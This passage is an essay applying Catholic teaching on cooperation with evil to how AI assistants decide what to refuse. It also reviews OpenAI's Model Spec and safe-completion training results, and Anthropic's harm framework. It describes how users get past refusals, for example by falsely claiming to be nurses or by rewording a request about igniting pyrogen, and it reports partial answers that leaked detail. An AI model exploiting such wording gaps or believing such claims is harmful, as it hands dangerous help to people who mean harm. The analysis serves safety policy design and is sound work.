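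Many requests fall between these two. Grisez accepts that a conscientious person can go through the whole list and still be unsure. He says she may then treat the arguments as equally strong and take either course, but only after she has gathered the facts and looked for motives that might be distorting her judgment. In *Sin, Cooperation in*, Klueg likewise advises anyone perplexed by such a problem to consult a prudent counsellor, because personal interest can distort judgment. A developer that earns money from answers has such an interest, so it has good reason to ask outsiders to review its rules on doubtful requests.

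### One answer or a standing policy

Grisez's list is for one person deciding about one act, but the people who write an assistant's rules decide how it will answer everyone who sends a particular message. Suppose that one in ten thousand people who ask about powers of attorney plans to misuse one, and that a million people ask in a year. Any single answer has a 0.01 per cent chance of going to a swindler, but the year's answers will go to about a hundred of them. There is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten thousand answers will go to a swindler.

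Considered individually, each answer is remote material cooperation at most, and usually isn't cooperation at all, because the user does nothing wrong. Considered as a whole, the policy of answering means the developer knowingly supplies a hundred swindlers a year. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second sounds much worse.

Catholic writers apply the idea of cooperation even when the helper can't identify the wrongdoers. *bioethics in brief cooperation with evil* says that people often foresee with reasonable certainty that they will be assisting a wrong, and one of its examples is what a bus driver can foresee about some of his passengers. Grisez's grocers cooperate with gluttony, although they usually can't tell which customers will overeat. So not knowing who the swindlers are doesn't by itself clear a developer of the charge of cooperation.

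The policy description doesn't change the grade of the cooperation, however. A grocer may be certain that some customer will overeat this week, but he doesn't intend it, so his cooperation remains material. It also remains remote, because having more customers doesn't remove any of the steps between the sale and the overeating. The same is true of an explanation, even if a hundred swindlers read it.

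The grocer is justified under either description because everybody needs food, overeating mostly harms the person who does it, and a glutton could easily shop elsewhere. The comparison supports answering questions about powers of attorney, since the answers are also useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere. But it is weaker on harm, because the person who loses her savings is not the person who asked. A developer can't assume that what excuses a grocer also excuses help with fraud or violence.

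The letter carrier differs from the grocer because someone else makes his rules. Grisez describes a conscientious young carrier who dislikes handling pornographic magazines and wonders whether he may deliver some of them. Grisez says he may if the postal service requires it, and that if its rules are unclear he may follow his superiors' judgment. This excuses the carrier, but it doesn't settle whether the postal service has good rules. Grisez also warns in *Christian Moral Principles* that someone who merely delivers messages for a wrongful scheme may be accepting consequences he ought not to.

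Davis makes similar allowances for people who don't choose what they distribute. He considers selling immoral newspapers proximate cooperation, which only the gravest reason could excuse. But he thinks a Catholic may sometimes run a railway stall with a monopoly on papers of every kind, because the stallholder is a distributor, much like a postal worker. He also forbids a chemist to stock drugs for abortion but says the case is perhaps different for an employee who sells them.

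Each answer an assistant gives resembles the carrier's delivery or the employee's sale. The developer is more like the postal service or the chemist, because it decides what everyone can get. It therefore has to justify its policy, and it can't do so by pointing out that each answer is harmless on its own. Aquinas made the ruler responsible for judging how people in general use a product, and much of that responsibility falls on the developer when the product is an assistant's answers.

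A large number of misusers is not enough to condemn a developer's policy. Doubling the number of people who ask about powers of attorney doubles the number of swindlers, but it also doubles the number of daughters who learn how to look after a parent's bills. The developer has to compare the number of people who misuse the answers with the number who benefit, and consider how much each group stands to lose or gain. Davis reasons this way about printers who set the type for heretical books. Some readers have permission to use the books to refute them, but those readers are few and the books harm many others. He concludes that only a very serious reason could justify the work, and only until the printer finds another job.

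Looking at the policy does stop the developer from rounding a small risk down to nothing. If one user in a million would use an answer to start an epidemic, each answer seems safe on its own, but after several million answers the developer should expect someone to try. Davis says that material cooperation is never lawful in a wrong that would do great harm to Church or State. He cannot mean that any chance of such harm rules out cooperation, because that would forbid teaching chemistry. But where one misuse could kill thousands of people, the harm from even very rare misuse can outweigh a great deal of ordinary benefit.

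Repetition also adds its own harms. Davis allows a person in need to borrow from a usurer, but not so often that he makes the usurer's business easier or more prosperous. Grisez describes a purchasing agent named Pedro who buys produce from growers who mistreat their migrant workers. Pedro doesn't intend the mistreatment, but as he keeps buying, it seems less and less important and repugnant to him. Employees who read reports of misuse every week could become hardened in the same way.

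A developer also has more opportunity to learn than a person making a single choice. Davis says that a nurse who doubts whether an operation is moral may assist, but should resolve the doubt for future cases. An assistant may receive the same doubtful question again, so its developer should find out in the meantime who asks it and what they do with the answer.

Farrell discusses a similar problem in economics, where millions of separate purchases together cause harm that no shopper intends. He is replying to the theologian Albino Barrera, who holds that even the smallest contribution to such harm matters morally and that everyone who contributes should help make amends. Farrell argues that people are responsible only for harm they can foresee and avoid. Shoppers can't investigate the conditions behind everything they buy, so he expects them to make better choices selectively.

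Farrell's argument excuses a shopper more easily than a developer, because a developer can study how people misuse a type of answer and then change that answer for everyone. In his example, someone lights a candle to read by and then sees another person using it to light a stick of dynamite. Lighting the candle was innocent, but whoever lit it now has a duty to stop the other person. A developer that discovers swindlers relying on one of its answers is in much the same position. It may not have to withdraw the answer, but it should at least try to make it less useful to them.

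### What a stated profession is worth

Users often say who they are, but the assistant usually can't check whether it's true. Suppose a user says she is a nurse and asks how much of a common sedative would be dangerous for an 80-year-old woman. If she is a nurse, misuse is less likely and there is a better reason to answer, since she may need to know the dose to keep a patient safe.

Davis discusses a comparable case, in which a Catholic bookseller may sell forbidden books to people who have permission to read them but may not display them openly for anyone to buy. The permission changes who is likely to be reading the book and why. Because it comes from the Church, it counts for more than the reader's own assurance that he can be trusted.

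An unsupported statement is weaker evidence, and it can become useless once people know that it works. Suppose a thousand people ask about the sedative, and ten of them want to hurt someone. Of the other 990, three hundred are nurses who say so. If three of the ten also claim to be nurses, the assistant learns nothing from the claim, because about 1 per cent of the people who make it are dangerous, the same as in the whole group. If all ten learn that the claim gets them an answer, they will all make it. Then about 3 per cent of the self-described nurses are dangerous and none of the other users are. A rule that answered only self-described nurses would then turn away 690 harmless people without stopping anyone who meant harm.

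The assistant should still consider what users say about themselves. Many people don't plan their lies, and some would be unwilling to tell one. A stated profession also helps the assistant answer suitably, since a nurse can use technical detail that would confuse a worried grandson. When the risks are modest, an ordinary, plausible statement can reasonably settle the doubt. The more harm a false statement could do, the less the assistant should rely on it. If an answer would be too dangerous to give to an anonymous user, such a statement shouldn't be enough to obtain it, because anyone can type one.

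A user who lies to get an answer also takes on much of the blame for what follows. Davis says that a person may call a witness in a serious matter even if he knows the witness will commit perjury, because the witness is free and obliged to tell the truth. Someone who in good faith answers a user pretending to be a nurse has an even better excuse, because he doesn't know about the lie. The developer can't rely on this excuse as fully, because it knows that some of the people who say they are nurses will be lying, even if it doesn't know whether this particular user is.

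An assistant has more reason to believe users who state a bad purpose than users who state a good one. Paul had nothing to gain by telling the assistant that he meant to trick his aunt, whereas someone who wants a dangerous answer has an obvious motive for claiming to be a nurse. The assistant can therefore believe Paul without proof and still be cautious about someone who claims to be a nurse, though it should keep in mind that a user who states a bad purpose may be joking or writing fiction.

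Verifying who users are changes the situation more than anything they say about themselves can. A hospital that provides an assistant to its own staff knows who they are, and some developers already reserve certain models for organisations they have vetted. Suppose that all three hundred nurses in the example prove their profession and that one of the ten dangerous users is also a nurse. Then one in 301 verified users, or about 0.3 per cent, is dangerous. The hospital can also find out who asked if a patient comes to harm, which should discourage misuse. But verification excludes people who have a good reason to ask but no credentials, such as family carers, and it requires users to give up some privacy.

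The assistant can often avoid the problem by changing its answer. It can state the usual safe limit for an older patient, describe the signs of an overdose and say when to call a doctor or a poison line. This gives a nurse or carer most of what she needs to keep the patient safe, but gives a poisoner less than he wanted. Someone who still needs to know the dangerous dose for her work can check a professional reference book or ask a pharmacist.

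Even verifying a user's profession only reduces doubt about their purpose, and the profession is irrelevant once the purpose is clear. If a verified nurse asks how to keep a sedative from showing up in a blood test after her patient's death, the assistant should refuse.

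## How do AI developers decide what to refuse?

AI developers usually can't verify who is asking or why, so they look mainly at what an answer could do. They estimate how likely people are to misuse it and how bad the misuse would be, and weigh this against the benefit of helping. This approach, which can be called misuse weighing, covers much of the same ground as Grisez's list, but it requires that someone can add the considerations up, at least roughly, which Grisez does not assume.

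### The arithmetic of a lock

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people a year ask an assistant how a lock works, that 20 of them intend theft, and that the answer raises each thief's chance of success by two percentage points. The answers would then lead to an expected 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 extra thefts a year, or two every five years. If each theft costs its victim $5,000, the expected harm is $2,000 a year, or two cents per question.

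Of the other 99,980 people, a few use the answer to get back into their own homes, some choose a better lock, and most satisfy their curiosity. Answering does more good than harm if the answer is worth more than two cents to the average honest user, which it almost certainly is.

The two percentage points are the uplift. The sum counts only the thefts that the answer adds, so if half of the 20 thieves would have succeeded anyway, their thefts don't count against it. In general, suppose N people ask, m of them mean harm, the answer raises each one's chance of success by u, each success does harm H, and the average honest user gains a benefit b. Answering is then worthwhile when

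(N − m) × b > m × u × H.

Suppose instead that the question is about a virus, and the 20 people want to start an epidemic that would do $5 billion of damage, a million times more than before. If everything else stays the same, the answers still produce 0.4 extra successes a year, but the expected harm is now $2 billion, or $20,000 per question. Hardly any explanation is worth that much to the person asking. The verdict changes from answering to refusing, although the users are just as honest and the answer helps each wrongdoer just as little.

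The figure of 20 is a guess, since nobody can count would-be burglars. A bad guess hardly matters for the lock, because even with 200 thieves the cost would be only 20 cents per question. For the virus, if the answer is worth $5 to each honest user, the benefit would exceed the harm only if fewer than one in 20 million people who asked were dangerous, and no developer could check that. So even someone who decides only by weighing benefits against harms has a good reason to adopt a fixed rule against the worst harms. The estimates matter most for harms between these two extremes.

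A developer can also make the answer less detailed. If giving only a general account of the virus cut the uplift from two percentage points to a thousandth of a point, the cost would fall from $20,000 to $10 per question. That is probably still too much for idle curiosity, but it might be worth it for a doctor or a biology student. The developer could then leave out more detail until the answer was worth giving to everyone.

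### OpenAI's rules on dual-use requests

No developer seems to publish sums like these. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, instead publishes rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to it in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and a larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. Three rules in the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), settle most dual-use requests.

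The rule on information hazards forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. It covers any step towards making, obtaining or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts without the step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic advice that could add to the risk. For example, it may describe methamphetamine, name its chemical components and explain its dangers, but it may not give exact quantities, temperatures or durations, and the rule makes no exception for historians.

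The rule on illicit behaviour applies when users ask for help with wrongdoing or show that they intend it. The assistant should refuse to give them guidance or improve their plans, even if it would give the same information to somebody else. In one pair of examples, the assistant calculates the volume of a bomb for a user who merely asks, but not for one who wants to build it. OpenAI explains that helping "would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". Under this rule, the assistant wouldn't explain powers of attorney to Paul, since he has said what he wants the explanation for.

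OpenAI says the assistant should assume the best when the user's purpose is unclear. A user who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders may lawfully trade their own company's shares. A shopkeeper who asks what shoplifting methods to look out for should get a list, though without detailed instructions. OpenAI concedes that a thief could also use the list, which it calls "not ideal", but says that withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. It treats the theft as human misuse rather than misbehaviour by the AI, and may act against the user's account.

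OpenAI also tells the assistant never to ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. Davis's shopkeeper, by contrast, should resolve his doubts about a purchase if he easily can. OpenAI's approach makes sense if questions mostly annoy honest users while dishonest ones lie. Its rule on political persuasion explicitly addresses such lying. If a man gives his age, mentions his two daughters and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate, the assistant should give him general arguments, not ones tailored to him. OpenAI points out that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

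The same document also forbids the assistant to report users on its own initiative. OpenAI monitors conversations automatically, and after human review it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe danger to the public. The company's staff, rather than the assistant, therefore decide whether to report a user, a question that the Pontifical Academy for Life discusses as passive cooperation.

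### Which rules are fixed and which weigh

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. The instructions of developers (here meaning businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) rank third, followed by those of users. Guidelines rank lowest, and hints from the context can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls root and system rules "hard rules" and most of the rest defaults.

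All three rules on dual-use requests are root rules, but applying them still takes judgment. The table gives examples from the October 2025 version.

| Rule | Authority | What the assistant has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual content involving minors | Root | Very little, apart from recognising non-graphic educational discussion |
| No information hazards | Root | How much detail would make an answer actionable |
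| No help with illicit behaviour | Root | Whether the user has shown a wrongful purpose |
| Assume best intentions | Root | Whether the request has a reasonable innocent meaning |
| No erotica or extreme gore | System | Whether the context is scientific, historical, artistic or the like |
| No gratuitous abuse | User | Whether the user has asked for it, as with a comic "roast" |
| Limit the side effects of actions | Root | How to balance caution against speed and cost |

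The last row most resembles weighing. OpenAI describes it as a "decision rubric", meaning a list of considerations for cases that no mechanical rule can settle. An agent should prefer reversible actions, keep them in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises, but it must also do the job quickly and well.

For dangerous information, OpenAI's staff do most of the weighing of benefits against harms when they decide what the rule should be. The assistant then applies the rule without estimating how many of the people who ask mean harm. Two of the reasons OpenAI gives for writing such detailed rules apply to refusals. The first is that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The second is that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all the decisions about what to refuse, and outsiders would have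 no way to debate them.

Fixed rules can also give a different result from weighing the harms and benefits of each request. The assistant must not give out private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online", so low uplift doesn't justify an exception. An assistant that weighed each request might give out a home address that anyone could find in seconds with a search engine. The fixed rule is probably better here, because collecting scattered details about a person saves a stalker time even if every detail is public.

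OpenAI's stated goals include preventing serious harm and maintaining its "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. The second goal could push its rules towards refusing requests that would embarrass the company without hurting anyone. Its commercial interest in keeping users pushes towards refusing less. Klueg's warning that personal interest distorts judgment applies to both interests.

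### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company therefore reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

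OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec seems to have changed the balance between defaults and firm limits only slightly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which are OpenAI's commitments not to help with things like terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and child abuse, are unchanged, and the order of authority is essentially the same.

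Two of the changes Mowshowitz lists concern agents. The rule on side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. A new note bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. That would help with a fraud divided among several agents, none of which sees the whole plan, at least if the agent assigning the work knows its purpose.

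Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases. This is a serious criticism because the document relies on examples. A rule against "actionable" detail doesn't settle how much a locksmith's apprentice should learn about a particular lock, and an example near the boundary would help more than another paragraph of principle. Constantin notes that OpenAI also admits its models don't yet fully follow the rules. Their behavior depends on how the company trains them.

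### How safe-completion training works

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could go wrong. The paper describes two requests to o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same information about how to ignite pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. o3 answered in full, with numbers, when the request read like a physics exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

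The model had learned to decide whether to refuse based on the question rather than on its answer. OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion training, focuses on the answer. It trains the model to help as far as a safety policy allows, usually by leaving out operational detail. GPT-5, the first model OpenAI trained this way, withheld the numbers even for the version that sounded like an exercise. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank.

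The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers give a model a request together with the written policy for that kind of request and tell it to consult the policy before answering. A second model discards examples with unsafe answers. The researchers then train on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so that the model learns to recall the policy by itself. For each request it has to choose one of three modes:

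- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which stays general and non-operational, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't rule it out entirely;
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In the second stage the model writes answers and receives a reward for each one. One grader gives the answer a helpfulness score h and another gives it a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

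r = h × s.

An answer that fully complies with the policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets s = 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets a value in between. An answer can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying goals through a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives.

Some invented scores show what the formula encourages. Suppose a user asks for something that would be dangerous in full detail.

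| Answer | h | s | r = h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| General explanation and a referral to a professional | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation scores highest, and the bare refusal scores poorly even though it is perfectly safe. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would give the full instructions 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which would reward the refusal only slightly more. When the scores are multiplied, a severely unsafe answer gets zero, however helpful it is.

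In effect, the formula sets a fixed limit against severe violations but weighs minor ones against helpfulness. If the answer with one detail too many had a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.64, higher than that of the fully compliant answer. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for as much helpfulness as possible while keeping strictly to the policy, but multiplying the two scores lets extra helpfulness offset a minor violation. How much it can offset depends on how harshly the grader marks the violation.

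The formula doesn't account for how many people ask or what share of them mean harm. The safety score measures how well an answer follows a written policy, so the people who write the policy have to consider those numbers beforehand. If they misjudge how many people misuse a kind of answer, training will teach the model to repeat their mistake reliably.

### Meaningful facilitation

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour along with the training. The old test was whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or something too similar. The new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which Yuan and colleagues say an answer meets if it "would materially lower the barrier to harmful action". This is close to uplift, though the form of the help also matters. Graders consider whether the answer gives a procedure, fixes a problem, discloses sensitive data or supplies ideas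 for wrongdoing.

If a user asks about car thieves' most effective strategies, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not targeted or highly actionable support. Explaining how the pins in a lock work would easily be allowed, but advising someone on why their attempt to open a particular lock keeps failing probably would not.

The new method replaces the judgment of intent only where the user's intent is unclear. If a user clearly intends harm, for example by saying he wants to blow up a building, the model should still politely refuse under the policy, even when the information he wants is general enough to give to anyone else.

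### What the tests found

Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new safety training in a controlled experiment, using two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is more realistic but harder to interpret, because GPT-5 Thinking was also newer, more capable and trained on different data.

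The main test used about 9,000 anonymised requests from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. Each model answered every request four times. A separate model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the requests into benign, dual-use and malicious, based only on their wording.

GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, and its answers were also more helpful. In the controlled experiment, the new training improved safety on dual-use requests but left it about the same on the other two kinds. This suggests that much of the 10-point gain on malicious requests came from other differences between the released models. The improvement on dual-use requests is better evidence for the method because it appeared in both comparisons.

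In the controlled experiment, the newly trained model was slightly less safe than the old one on malicious requests about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues mention this in a footnote and argue that the extra failures were probably less serious. One would expect such failures from a model that has learned to look for something helpful to say, because a partial answer, unlike a flat refusal, sometimes reveals too much to a malicious user.

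In the controlled experiment, helpfulness scores rose only slightly on benign and dual-use requests but by more than a full point on malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so the new model could gain a point on malicious requests by adding safety advice to its refusals, without helping anyone do wrong.

To measure how serious the failures were, the researchers had a model rate unsafe answers by the severity and likelihood of harm combined, the same factors used in weighing misuse. The model didn't see OpenAI's policy. Under the new training, unsafe answers shifted towards lower ratings in both comparisons.

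The clearest figures come from 620 biology-related requests, many of which could have led to dangerous answers. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7 per cent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the difference between the models was larger across all answers. In the controlled experiment, the new training left safety on these requests about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point.

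Severity matters a great deal for biology, as the virus example shows. A developer that can't prevent every unsafe answer should want the remaining ones to lack the detail that would make an attack possible. GPT-5 Thinking gave few unsafe answers, and only 3.7 per cent of those carried a high risk, but even that can be too many when the possible harm is an epidemic.

OpenAI also had people compare answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which answer, and they judged safety for themselves without seeing the company's policy.

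| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, old training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, new training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers preferred the newer answers overall when asked to consider both safety and helpfulness. They also gave the newer answers the lowest safety rating a third less often in the controlled experiment, and gave it to GPT-5 Thinking half as often as to o3.

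These ratings are useful because they don't depend on a model grading another model by OpenAI's own rules. The reviewers had a good record on office-type work, but someone without training in chemistry or computer security could easily miss the one detail that makes an answer dangerous. Neither the reviewers nor the automatic graders could see what users did with the answers. The tests show that the new training produces answers that look safer and more useful, but they don't measure how many crimes it prevented, which is the number required for the lock calculation.

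### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic, which makes Claude, described how it weighs harms in two posts from 2025, *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* and *Building Safeguards for Claude*. Its staff consider five kinds of harm that a use of AI might cause: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to people's autonomy. For each, they consider factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last, how much AI contributes to it, and whether the company could reduce it.

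Much of this overlaps with Grisez, who also asks about likelihood, numbers and duration. The technology's contribution is close to uplift in the lock example. Anthropic uses the framework to guide people who write policies, not as a formal scoring system, so it doesn't produce a figure like two cents per question. This avoids false precision but makes the results harder to check, because two careful people could go through the same list and disagree about whether an assistant should explain how to find a hidden tracker.

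Anthropic's training seems to have moved in a similar direction to OpenAI's. Yuan and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to prefer answers that complied with its policy and were more helpful. The training used preferences between answers rather than explicitly combining separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

### Restricting who can ask

Developers can also change who receives an answer rather than the answer itself. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, in August 2026 the company offered approved defenders two levels of access to its models for cybersecurity work, under the name Daybreak. Defenders are people whose job is to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI recommends the first level, Daybreak Blue, which includes general-purpose models, for most defensive work.

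In the lock calculation, approval reduces m, the number of people who mean harm. Suppose vetting cut the dangerous users in the virus example from 20 per 100,000 to one. The expected harm would fall from $20,000 to $1,000 per question. That is still far more than an answer is worth to a curious member of the public, but approved users may also gain much more from one. A security engineer who finds a flaw in software used by millions can prevent losses far greater than $1,000.

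A defender who has permission to test one company's network could still use the same technique against another's. OpenAI therefore limits Daybreak to "explicitly authorized engagements", so a defender needs permission for the job as well as OpenAI's approval.

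## Where do the two methods give different answers?

The cooperation test and misuse weighing agree about most ordinary requests. Under both, an assistant would explain to a stranger how a lock works and refuse to write Paul's letter to his aunt. They are more likely to disagree when an answer adds almost nothing to what a wrongdoer could already do, or when the possible harm is enormous or trivial. OpenAI's published rules sometimes differ from both because they contain prohibitions that weighing alone wouldn't produce.

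### The volume of a bomb

Under the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant should work out the volume of a spherical bomb for a curious user and add that explosives are dangerous. But it should refuse if the user needs the volume to buy enough explosives to build one.

Both methods allow the assistant to answer the curious user. He has shown no wrongful purpose, the formula for the volume of a sphere is in school geometry books, and knowing it doesn't noticeably help anyone cause an explosion.

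A developer that only weighed harms against benefits would have no strong reason to answer or to refuse the user who wants to build the bomb. Everyone who sends that message has declared a bad purpose, so apart from people who are joking, no honest users would benefit from an answer. But an answer would also barely help him build the bomb, since he could do the calculation on his phone.

OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse what the user is doing. Endorsing it could mean sharing the user's intention, which would make the help formal cooperation, or encouraging the user, which theologians treat separately.

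Shared intention is the less plausible reading. Someone can work out the volume of a sphere without wanting a bomb to go off, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. In *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, Grisez says he doesn't know what "implicit" could mean when applied to an act of the will, because people are aware of what they intend. Observers who call an intention implicit are inferring it from someone's behaviour. (On Flannery's broader reading of formal cooperation, the calculation would probably count.)

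Encouragement fits better. To decide who owes compensation for an injustice, medieval authors listed nine ways of being involved in one, including counselling it, consenting to it, inciting it by flattery and aiding it. Some later textbooks called all nine "modes of cooperation". Grisez thinks this confused cooperation with scandal, because a person who counsels a wrong leads somebody else into it. The user with the bomb has already made up his mind, so an approving answer wouldn't lead him into wrongdoing. It might reassure him, and Grisez treats reassurance as a bad side effect of material cooperation.

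In 1968, Roger Roy took Liguori to mean that a helper cooperates formally only if he both shares the wrongdoer's bad intention and strengthens it. Roy relied on a passage where Liguori says that a helper would formally concur in a thief's sin if he positively influenced the thief's bad will. Grisez replies that Liguori was discussing the theft there strictly as a sin. In Grisez's view, a helper who wants a determined thief to succeed cooperates formally even if he doesn't influence the thief's will. The bomb calculation isn't formal cooperation on either view, because both require the helper to share the wrongdoer's intention.

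OpenAI doesn't accept that a disclaimer makes harmful help acceptable, as it ought to if encouragement were the only problem. In one of its examples of a bad answer, the assistant says it can't help with a bomb and then gives the volume of a sphere of the same size. OpenAI comments that this answer "denies the intent but helps anyway". Grisez says that people believe a protest against wrongdoing only if it matches what the protester does, which suggests why such disclaimers are unconvincing.

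The cooperation test gives a simpler reason to refuse. The help is material and fairly remote, since the user still has to get the explosives and build the device. But the wrong is extremely grave, no good purpose depends on his knowing the volume, and a disclaimer doesn't supply one. The verdict would be the same if the answer were a bare number in a spreadsheet, which nobody could mistake for approval.

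### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI lets its assistant transform harmful text that a user has pasted in, even if the assistant would refuse to write the same text. It may translate, summarise, classify or format the text, or improve its grammar. It must work from what the user supplied, so it may not fill in missing parts or fetch a document from a link. OpenAI's main reason is that a user who already has the text gains little from a new version of it, especially as many simpler tools can translate or check spelling. These tasks also have legitimate uses, such as helping a website's moderators decide which posts to remove.

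OpenAI's examples are mild. In one, the assistant gives a German translation of a question about whether cannabis is legal and where to get it. In another, it turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. Both methods allow these, and more serious cases too. For example, a woman who receives a threatening letter in a language she can't read has a good reason to want a translation, and an assistant that translates it isn't contributing to the threat.

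The methods also agree when the user has stated a bad purpose. The exception applies only to OpenAI's rules on restricted and sensitive content, so the rule against helping with illicit behaviour still covers Paul's letter, whatever he wants done to it. The exception also applies only to information, so an agent couldn't justify sending the letter by saying it was merely passing on Paul's text.

The two methods give different answers when a user asks for help with text that looks ready for use in a fraud and doesn't say why he has it. Suppose he pastes in an English letter in which a grandson begs for bail money, and asks for a fluent Italian translation. On OpenAI's reasoning, the translation adds little because he already has the letter. But he can't use the letter to deceive an Italian grandmother unless she can read it. If he is a swindler, the assistant has written the words he will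 use to deceive her, so its help is immediate cooperation.

The direction of the translation is useful evidence of the user's purpose. People who want to understand a suspicious letter ask for it in their own language, while people who want to use one ask for it in the victim's. Similarly, an investigator rarely needs the grammar of a fraudulent letter improved. There are exceptions, such as a charity that wants to warn its Italian members, and under Davis's rule for shopkeepers the assistant would look for some assurance of such a purpose. OpenAI doesn't let the assistant ask about intentions to decide whether to refuse, so it would probably translate. It would do better to describe the trick in Italian, so that the charity could warn its members without a swindler getting a usable letter.

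A developer that weighs harms could reply that a free translation program would produce the same letter in seconds. That reply is fair for a short letter but much weaker for dangerous instructions in a language the user can't read, because a user who has the text may still be unable to use it. OpenAI's rule is unclear about this. It permits translation but forbids the assistant to clarify instructions meant for a harmful activity, and a translation is the clarification that someone who can't read the original needs most.

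### Facts that anyone can look up

People also often argue for answering questions in general because the information is freely available. They say that if a wrongdoer would find it anyway, giving it to him does no harm. In the lock calculation, the uplift would then be zero, and so would the expected harm, however terrible the crime.

The premise is often false, though, because a fact can be on the internet without a particular person finding it, recognising it as correct and bothering to use it. If 90 out of 100 wrongdoers would have found it elsewhere, the answer still helps the other 10.

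The argument also goes wrong when every developer relies on it. Suppose five assistants can each explain something otherwise hard to find. Each developer can truthfully say that a refusal would only send the user to one of the other four. All five assistants then answer, although by refusing together they could have kept the information from most people who would misuse it.

Even when a user really would find the information anyway, that fact has limited force in the cooperation test. Liguori requires a just reason for helping, and "he would find it anyway" only weakens the case for refusing without giving a reason to help. This hardly matters when a stranger asks an ordinary question, because helping the honest users who ask it is plenty of reason to answer. But when a user has stated a bad purpose, there may be no just reason to answer him.

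Help that a wrongdoer could get elsewhere is easier to excuse when it is remote than when it is close. For remote help, the textbooks require only a slight reason if the wrongdoer can manage without the helper. An assistant could therefore explain in general terms how burglar alarms work to nearly anyone who hasn't said they plan a burglary.

Proximate help requires a less serious reason when it is easily available elsewhere, but the reason must still be grave, according to the textbooks. Suppose a man says that he is going to beat up a former colleague and asks where the colleague works now. He could find the answer on the new employer's website in a few seconds. The assistant should still refuse, because it has no good reason to tell him, let alone a grave one. Grisez also points out that victims often see those who helped as taking part in the injustice, and learning that the address was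 public would hardly make the colleague feel better about the assistant's answer.

The availability of help elsewhere can't excuse immediate cooperation. Paul could probably find a template for a fraudulent letter online, but an assistant that writes one for him is still writing the lie that Ruth will read. Availability can't excuse formal cooperation either, because a helper who wants the fraud to succeed has the same bad intention whether or not somebody else would help.

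Liguori gave little weight to whether a refusal would stop the wrong. According to Grisez, he considered whether charity towards the wrongdoer might require someone to withhold help to hinder him. He set the idea aside because charity doesn't oblige people to accept grave inconvenience.

OpenAI's privacy rule is closer to the test than to weighing. It makes no exception for information that is already online, including leaked social security numbers and credit card details.

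### Knowledge with a very small chance of causing a catastrophe

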